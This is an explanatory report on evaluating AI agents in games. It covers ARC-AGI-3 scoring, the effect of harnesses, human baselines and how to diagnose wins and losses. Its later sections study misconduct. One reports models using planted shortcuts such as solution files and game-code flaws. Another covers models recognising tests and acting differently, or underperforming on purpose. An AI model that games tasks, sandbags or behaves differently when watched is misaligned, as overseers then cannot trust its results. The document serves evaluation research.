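The ARC Prize Foundation's 135 games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), come with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. In one game, which Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) use as an example in *VISTA*, black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player must work out that the goal is to cover all the yellow targets. A later level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

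Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder, so scores on public and semi-private games aren't comparable.

### Who the human players were

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and had to stop after 30 minutes. About ten people tried each game.

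A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. Developers revised games that failed this test, and the foundation tried out 414 candidates in all. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by design, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved. All ten players who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another.

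Requiring two winners also lets some very hard games through. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* similarly notes that "100%" on the foundation's previous benchmark meant that at least two people had solved at least part of each task.

### How the score works

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, the level earns

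(*h*/*a*)²

If a human needs 10 actions to finish a level and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%, compared with 10% without the square. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and thinking doesn't count as an action.

Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score, so an agent that completes only the first three can earn at most 40%.

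The choice of baseline player matters as much as squaring the ratio. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. In April, the foundation switched to the median player on each level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If the second-best player takes 10 actions and the median player takes 15, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median one. The median player would have scored 44% under the old rule.

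ARC Prize cited luck as one reason for the change. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, however well the player did afterwards.

The median includes only people who completed the level, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored much lower, at 48% on the public games.

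The forum user momom2 called the contrast between humans at 100% and models below 1% "basically p-hacking", because the rules guarantee a high human score and penalize any lower one. This is a fair criticism of the 100%, but the square can't explain the models' low scores. The best model scored 0.50% at launch, and without the square the same runs would have scored at most √0.005, or about 7%.

momom2 also objected that the score can't measure superhuman play, and this has become a real limitation. A level can earn at most 115% and a whole game at most 100%, so a model that needs half as many actions as people gets the same result as one that needs slightly fewer. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. Anyone who reuses the score should decide which version they mean.)

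### Scores since the launch

The foundation tests models in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and summarises long conversations.

The table combines the launch scores from *ARC-AGI-3* with later scores from OpenAI's post and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All of these scores are from the semi-private games. The December scores are from a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which doesn't specify the set of games.

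| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
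| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness can also change what a tester concludes about other settings. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed it. With the Provider Adapter, its scores ranged only from 96.7%, with no reasoning effort, to 99.9%. A tester who used only the Standard harness would have concluded that these games require a lot of reasoning before each move.

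### The same model in a different harness

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

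The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. Opus 5 had scored 40.7% on the public games in the official harness, so Sol was still slightly behind.

Han and colleagues went further with VISTA, a harness that shows the model images and lets it look again at any earlier frame. They added its features one at a time, so each row of this table includes the changes above it:

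| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with frames as text | 13.3% |
| Frames as images | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets long | 65.8% |
| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.1% |
| Access to every earlier frame | 94.1% |
| Exact colours of chosen pixels | 99.0% |

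The gain from each step depends on the order in which the steps are added. Images added 34 points at the start, but when Han and colleagues put text frames back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with images. Images may have helped at first by leaving room for more of the game's history, since a text frame takes about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308.

VISTA also raised Claude Opus 5 from 40.7% to 100%, but that comparison is less controlled because the model ran at a higher reasoning setting in VISTA.

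In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes the rules it has inferred as a computer program. The harness runs the program on every past move and reports wrong predictions. The model can then use the program to search for a series of moves that reaches a goal. The harness plays those moves one by one and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

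Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, ordinary coding harnesses in which models can also run code and keep notes. These are much better controls than the official harness, where the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
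| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

They also removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with ordinary prose reduced the score to 58.8%, and removing the search tools reduced it to 59.2%. Removing the automatic stop after a wrong prediction reduced it the most, to 52.4%. Without the stop, 58% of the agent's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. In one game, the agent assumed it could use a refuelling station twice, carried on for 42 actions after the first sign of trouble and ran out of energy.

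### Does a harness reveal ability or supply it?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models "do not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments" but need the right harness to use what they know. The weights are the same in every harness, and in Schema the model itself has to infer the rules and write the program.

*ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite position on harnesses built for particular games. Their designers may have put part of the solution into the harness, in which case the score partly measures human ingenuity. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation published a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The improvement therefore doesn't appear to be general, though the model could play the first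 game well with the right support.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, later said that official scores can't use a harness made for the benchmark but can use general settings available to every user of a provider's software, The Decoder reported. He conceded that different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal.

The evidence suggests that a harness that only preserves memory reveals ability the model already has. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games without any advice on how to play. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so deleting a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that the human players didn't have.

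A search tool can try thousands of move sequences, which neither the bare model nor the human testers did. The testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. Schema's score therefore reflects both the model and its tools. VISTA also keeps a perfect record of past frames, which is more than a person could remember, although the model still has to decide what to look at.

Both harnesses' ARC-AGI-3 results come from the public games, which could have been in the models' training data. Prior exposure can't explain why the same model improves so much in a new harness, but the harness could be helping the model use knowledge of these particular games. Running the harnesses on unseen games would show whether this is happening.

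The harness can change what a nightmare condition tests. Recovering a hidden mapping depends on remembering earlier answers, so if the harness deletes the model's reasoning between rounds, a test meant to measure inference also partly measures note-taking. To check for this, a tester can run the clean and nightmare conditions in both a minimal harness and one that preserves reasoning. If the drop in performance from clean to nightmare largely disappears in the second harness, memory was the main problem.

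### Matching people and models

ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information. They had the same prompt and the same list of actions, but their circumstances differed in several ways that a tester should either equalise or report:

| Condition | People in ARC-AGI-3 | Models in the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Text or images | Coloured frames on a screen | Frames as text |
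| Notes and memory | Their own memory, with no scratch pad | Visible notes, sometimes without earlier hidden reasoning |
| Time | A prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a limit of 30 | Differs with the model and provider |
| Number of actions | No stated maximum | Five times the human median for each level |
| Tokens | Not applicable | A limited history, plus reasoning |
| Practice games | About nine different games in a session | None in the test, but possibly public games in training |
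| Retries after errors | An accidental key press counts if it affects the game | Retries inside the model don't count |

The format alone can change how models compare with people. In the five text versions built for *DiG-bench*, people no longer needed fewer steps than models, although the researchers couldn't reproduce the original logic exactly.

A limit on actions can greatly reduce an agent's score when levels must be completed in order. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and argues that this hardly affects the score because such a level would earn at most 4%. But suppose an agent needs six times the human number on the first of five levels, while it works out the controls, and then plays the rest at human speed. It would score 94% without the limit, but zero if the limit ends the game.

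The human baseline should also come from the same condition. TurnBench's five human players took an average of 38 turns to win in Nightmare mode and 20 in Classic mode. If a tester used the Classic average as the baseline for the squared score, typical human play in Nightmare mode would earn only 28%.

Testers also need to report restarts. Restarting a level in ARC-AGI-3 counts as an action (Rodionov, 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*). Replaying a whole game is a bigger advantage. For the first Schema results, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. A player who wins half of all attempts would appear to win 75% of games under a best-of-two rule. The later paper reports each model separately,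 which makes its figures easier to interpret.

Action counts measure how much experience a player needs, but not the cost of its thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The best run with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less, at about $342 per game. Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

A competition can fix the computing budget instead. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. That score measures what the system can do with those resources, so it isn't directly comparable with the score from a run that cost tens of thousands of dollars.

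### What repeated play improves

Practice is part of the budget too. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from playing the same game many times. The game is Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based adventure in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI gave the models the rulebook, a card database and a map. The models played 10 or 30 games, could take notes, and knew that only the last 20% would count.

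Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no clear improvement over 30 games. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but they did so from the first game.

One reason was poor tactics. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage and gets about 15 rounds in a day. Random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got about eight.

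The models also explored too little. The player builds a deck before each game, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Epoch AI counts 32 broad types of deck, yet every model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as quickly as possible to get to the games that counted. Testers who report that a model had 30 practice games should therefore check whether it used them to practise.

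To test whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. The guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21. Epoch AI has since written a more detailed guide, which helped more. The models could therefore make some use of good advice they had failed to work out themselves.

These results are from July 2026 and come mostly from a simple harness, though using Claude Code and Codex instead didn't help much in a few informal trials. In other settings, models can retain what they learn. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra with Schema in MazeBench, a large world of connected puzzle rooms. The agent discovered that the player slides on ice until something stops it, recorded this rule in its program, and used it again in a different room about 25,000 actions later. Nobody has reported testing Schema on Earthborne Rangers,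 so it is unclear whether a better way of storing rules would help there.

### What "humans find it easy" can support

Suppose five novices try a game and all win. This proves that untrained people can win it and suggests that most similar people could. But the 95% Wilson interval for the share who could win runs from 57% to 100%, so four in ten similar people might still lose. If all five are students from the same department, the result may not apply to the general public.

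If the same five people play more games, we get a better estimate of how well those five play, but we still learn little about how much people differ.

ARC-AGI-3 spread its 486 players over hundreds of games, so its sample supports claims about people's performance across the whole set much better than claims about any one game. With hundreds of players on a single game, a tester could estimate how many people win, how long they take and how widely their results vary. If all 486 had played one game and 42% had solved it, the 95% confidence interval for the solve rate would run from about 38% to 46%. For one public game, which 2 of 14 people solved, the interval is 4% to 40%. The baseline for that game's last level rests on just those two people, because nobody else completed it.

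Expert baselines instead measure how well a person can do after a lot of practice. MazeBench uses the median of the 50 best players on its leaderboard, who had played for an average of 37 hours. EBR-bench compares models with a single experienced player who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI guesses that a beginner would complete between 0 and 8, and that the models did better than many beginners would. The same model could therefore score above a beginner baseline and far below an expert one.

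## Finding out why an agent won or lost

The record of a lost game can narrow down the cause, and replaying part of the game with one change can confirm it. Wins need checking too, because an agent may have found the answer in a file instead of working it out.

### Reading the record

Six questions, taken in order, cover most losses:

| Question | Sign of a fault in the record | Extra run that would confirm it |
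|---|---|---|
| Did the agent follow the format? | The harness rejected a reply, or the reply broke off before the move | The same position with a simpler format or a higher output limit |
| Did it understand the rules? | It assumed that Verifier 1 checks card 1 | The same position with the rule restated |
| Did it keep track of the state? | It contradicted an earlier result or repeated a query for no reason | The same position with an accurate list of results |
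| Did it draw the right conclusion? | Its notes were accurate, but its claim didn't follow from them | The same position with the correct conclusion supplied |
| Did it act on the conclusion? | It stated the right conclusion and made a move that didn't fit | The same position with an instruction to state the conclusion just before moving |
| Did it stop at the right time? | It submitted while other codes were still possible | The same game with a compulsory final check |

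The order matters because one fault can produce the signs of all the later ones. For example, an agent that trusts the labels will draw wrong conclusions even from accurate notes.

A solver that checks whether a game is winnable can also answer the fourth question. If yellow is 4 in every combination the solver hasn't ruled out, the agent was justified in saying that yellow is 4. Otherwise it was guessing, even if yellow turns out to be 4. TurnBench's analysis of persistent errors compared claims with the truth, so it would have counted a lucky guess as correct.

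### Testing a diagnosis

A diagnosis based on the game record is only a hypothesis. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the main cause of it.

People also disagree about where an agent went wrong. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 failures in which earlier annotators had marked a single faulty step, and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of those 14, the agent had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes.

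Their alternative is to edit the suspected step and rerun the task from there. If the agent now succeeds, the hypothesis gains support. If it follows the edit and still fails, the hypothesis was wrong. On two sets of assistant tasks, this turned 18–28% of the failures into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses, which left many undecided. Different edits sometimes rescued the same task, so a failure may not have a single cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes single steps and reruns what follows, and it repaired many failures this way.

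An agent may win a replay by luck, so the tester should also replay the position several times without the edit as a control. Edits can also fail or do harm. In *Answer Engineering* (2026), models sometimes kept returning to an early hypothesis despite repeated corrections, and some runs that had been correct went wrong after an edit. The tester can check for harm by making the same edit in games that the agent won.

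### What the model knows, reports and does

Questions three to five are hard to separate from a record alone. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside models to compare what they had observed, what they believed and what they did. They used three classes of games, each with something hidden:

- Repeated matrix games. Two players each choose A or B every round, and the points depend on both choices. The opponent's tendency to choose A is hidden.
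- Generalized Kuhn Poker. Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The other players' cards are hidden.
- The Chameleon. Four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word that one of them doesn't know, then vote on who that is.

While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the hidden state *h* just before the model chose its move and fitted a simple formula, *Wh* + *b*, to predict the hidden fact from it. They tested this "internal probe" on games they hadn't used to fit it. For a "verbal probe", they asked the model about the same fact in words. The internal probe requires access to a model's hidden states, so they used the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

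The internal probe was more accurate for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. To check whether the formula was doing the reasoning itself, they also fitted one to the raw information in the prompt. This second formula was nearly as good at estimating how often the opponent played A, which is mostly counting. But it was no better than chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced, so the model must have done some of that reasoning.

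These internal estimates became less reliable when the model had to combine several steps and as games went on. If one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. Llama's estimates moved by about the right amount at first and by too little later. The opponent's first and latest moves were also the easiest to recover from Llama's hidden state, and the middle ones the hardest. A tester who wants to know whether an agent has kept track of the moves should therefore ask about the middle of the game.

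The next link, from belief to action, was also weak. In one set of payoffs from the study's prompts, A earns 3.7 points if the opponent chooses A and 9.1 if the opponent chooses B, while B earns 8.5 and 4.2 in the same two cases. Against an opponent who plays A 28% of the time, A earns 7.6 points on average and B earns 5.4. Against one who plays A 63% of the time, A earns 5.7 and B earns 6.9.

A model could have raised its expected payoff in about 95% of games by always making the best move for its own internal estimate. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the comparison used the probabilities that the model gave to A and B. A model that gave the better move a 99% chance would still count as having room to improve. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Failure to use beliefs explains only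 part of this shortfall. When payoffs are random, about half of all games have one move that is better whatever the opponent does, so the player only has to compare the payoffs. Scoring those games separately would show how much of the shortfall involves beliefs.

Some of the bad moves came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best move, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it was much less likely to choose B when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference was for the letter, not for the first option. This kind of bias could easily affect a game with scrambled labels, so testers should vary which label goes with the right answer.

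Sobotka and colleagues also altered the models' hidden states to push them towards a different estimate. In the matrix games, this shifted play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the moves more, but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

Models that could reason in writing before moving did better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually gave more accurate estimates and showed little letter bias, though their updates still weakened over time. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, would have gained by following its own stated estimate in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. A tester can run this comparison on any model, since it requires only the model's stated estimate and a calculation of the best move.

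An agent can hold a wrong belief and lose for a different reason. In one version of the matrix games, Llama's hidden states gave the least information about the opponent's type, yet it chose the best move 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type.

### How far to trust written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a mistake directly, as when a TurnBench player wrote that it hadn't tested a verifier it had queried a round earlier. The reasoning is weaker evidence of why the model made a particular move. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when models decided whether to refuse a request, their thinking text largely justified a decision that was detectable before the thinking began. This is probably less of a problem in long puzzles, where a model can rarely know the answer before working through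 the steps.

Omissions from a model's stated reasoning are harder to interpret. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), models were less likely to acknowledge a cue's influence when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. False feedback in a game often arrives through a tool, so a model could follow it without mentioning it. The tester can check whether the false feedback affected a move by replaying the move with the true result.

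### Wins by shortcut

A win can be as misleading as a loss, because the agent may have cheated. ImpossibleBench detects cheating by making honest success impossible, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) counts it in games that an honest player can win. The paper uses 21 text games, including Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence of colours from feedback on each guess. The agent also gets a simulated file system with shortcuts planted in it. Every action passes through a program that records when the agent uses a shortcut, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards.

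Twelve models played each game in five runs of three games and kept their memory between games within a run. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model used a shortcut at least once.

| Planted shortcut | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 12.7% | 0%, three models | 56.3%, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| A flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50%, Qwen3.6 Plus |
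| A file containing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0%, five models | 60%, GLM-5.1 |
| A file that changes what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0%, seven models | 31.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A model's use of one shortcut is a poor guide to its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited flaws in the code in 28% of runs.

The count doesn't show an agent's motive. The prompts for the main test told agents they had access to the files and didn't forbid them to look around, so an agent that opened a solution file out of curiosity counts as cheating. Roth and colleagues argue that most of the behaviour was deliberate, because some models wrote that they were exploiting a flaw, and a model that had used a shortcut once almost always did so again. Forbidding shortcuts reduced their use but didn't end it.

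Making a game harder led to more shortcuts across most models and games. For example, the researchers cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, which leaves an honest player little chance. A nightmare condition may therefore produce more false wins than the clean condition, and the drop in the win rate would then understate the drop in honest play. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect by comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer shortcuts under this pressure.

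Reporting honest wins takes some care. Roth and colleagues give the win rate among games in which the agent used no shortcut. If agents cheat mainly in hard games, the games left over are easier than average. Suppose an agent plays 100 games, with these invented results:

| Games | Played | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, no shortcut used | 50 | 40 |
| Hard, no shortcut used | 20 | 4 |
| Hard, shortcut used | 30 | 30 |

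The agent won 74 of the 100 games, but 30 of those wins relied on a shortcut. It won 44 of the 70 games without a shortcut, or 63%, but this rate overstates its ability because it leaves out 30 hard games. Counting only the 44 honest wins out of 100 understates its ability, because the agent might have won some of those 30 games honestly. At its usual rate of one in five for hard games, it would have won six of them, for an overall win rate of 50%. The tester should report all the counts and, if possible, run the same 100 games with the shortcuts removed.

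*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports the shortcut rate per run of three games and the honest win rate per single game, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The figures measure how well models recognise a test when asked, not how often they think about being tested during a game.

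In some settings models often mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test, but in others they rarely do. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal in the hidden states of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real chats. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the test prompts showed no sign that the model had recognized a test. The lack of any mention therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to notice, although the signal may partly reflect differences in topic and style between the two sets of prompts.

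The UK AI Security Institute found that models mentioned the possibility of a test much more often when given chances to sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases with reasoning, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A more realistic harness reduced such remarks. On ordinary coding tasks in that harness, the best model could tell the test from real use only 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, so a realistic harness isn't enough when the task itself is implausible.

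An absurdly hostile game probably makes models more likely to recognise a test for the same reason, although none of these studies varied hostility alone. Reasoning models may be especially likely to notice. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the "thinking" versions of three models recognised tests 9 to 31 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions, picking up on cues such as an "unusually structured specification".

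A player of Turing Machine knows that it is playing a game, and this tells it nothing about the secret code. Recognition matters more when the test depends on the player taking the situation seriously:

- If the feedback is secretly false, a player that suspects a test may check more than it would in real work, and the result will overstate its vigilance.
- If the prompt contains a threat, a player that doesn't believe it may ignore it, and the result will understate the effect of a real one.
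- If the game offers a shortcut, a player may behave well because someone is watching, or use the shortcut because nothing real is at stake.

A model may also do badly on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found prompts that led several older models to do this, sharply lowering their scores.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A tester can search the game record for remarks about being tested and count them, but comparing games with and without such remarks doesn't show whether recognising the test affected the result, because harder games may prompt both more remarks and more losses. A better check is to play each game in two versions, one with a sentence saying that this is a test and one with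 a neutral sentence of the same length. The tester can also present the game as ordinary work. Sobotka and colleagues rewrote their matrix games as a chief executive's business decisions, and the models' estimates showed the same main weaknesses.

### A lost game with scrambled labels

The following game is invented. It uses the four cards from the earlier game with the secret code 241, which compare yellow with 4, count the 3s, compare blue with yellow, and name the smallest digit. The harness has shuffled the labels and told the agent so. The agent makes six queries:

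| Code | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Verifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 | FAIL | FAIL | PASS | Not tested |
| 142 | PASS | PASS | Not tested | PASS |

The agent writes that all four verifiers have now passed, submits 142 and loses.

The agent's first error is in its conclusion, which relies on four passes that belong to two different codes. The scrambled labels don't seem to be the cause, because the agent mentions the shuffle in its notes and never matches a label to its own card. The format is also correct, and the notes record every result accurately.

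The agent even had enough information to reject 142. Verifier 3 passed 321, and no criterion on any card fits both codes, so the verifier would have failed 142 whichever card it was checking. Yellow is 2 in 321 and 4 in 142, only 321 contains a 3, blue is larger than yellow in 321 and smaller in 142, and the smallest digit is purple in 321 and blue in 142.

There are two likely explanations. The agent may have lost sight of which code Verifier 3 had tested, or it may have thought that passes for different codes add up. The tester replays the game 20 times from just before the submission with each of these changes:

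| Change | Wins out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| An unrelated sentence | 3 |
| A list of results, arranged by code | 4 |
| A reminder that all the passes must be for the same code | 15 |
| The true mapping | 16 |

The list hardly helped, so poor memory wasn't the main problem. The reminder did help, which suggests that the agent had misunderstood the rules about when it was safe to submit, although the error first looked like a faulty conclusion.

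Supplying the true mapping also turned most of the games into wins. Under that mapping, Verifier 3 checks which digit is smallest, so its pass for 321 means that purple is the smallest, which rules out 142. The shuffle hid this contradiction, which could have exposed the misunderstanding, but it didn't cause the misunderstanding.

The reminder might also have worked just by hinting that 142 was wrong. To find out, the tester adds it right before the correct submission in games the agent won. If the agent still submits the right code, the tester can include the reminder in the prompts for both Classic and Nightmare mode and measure the difference between the two modes again.
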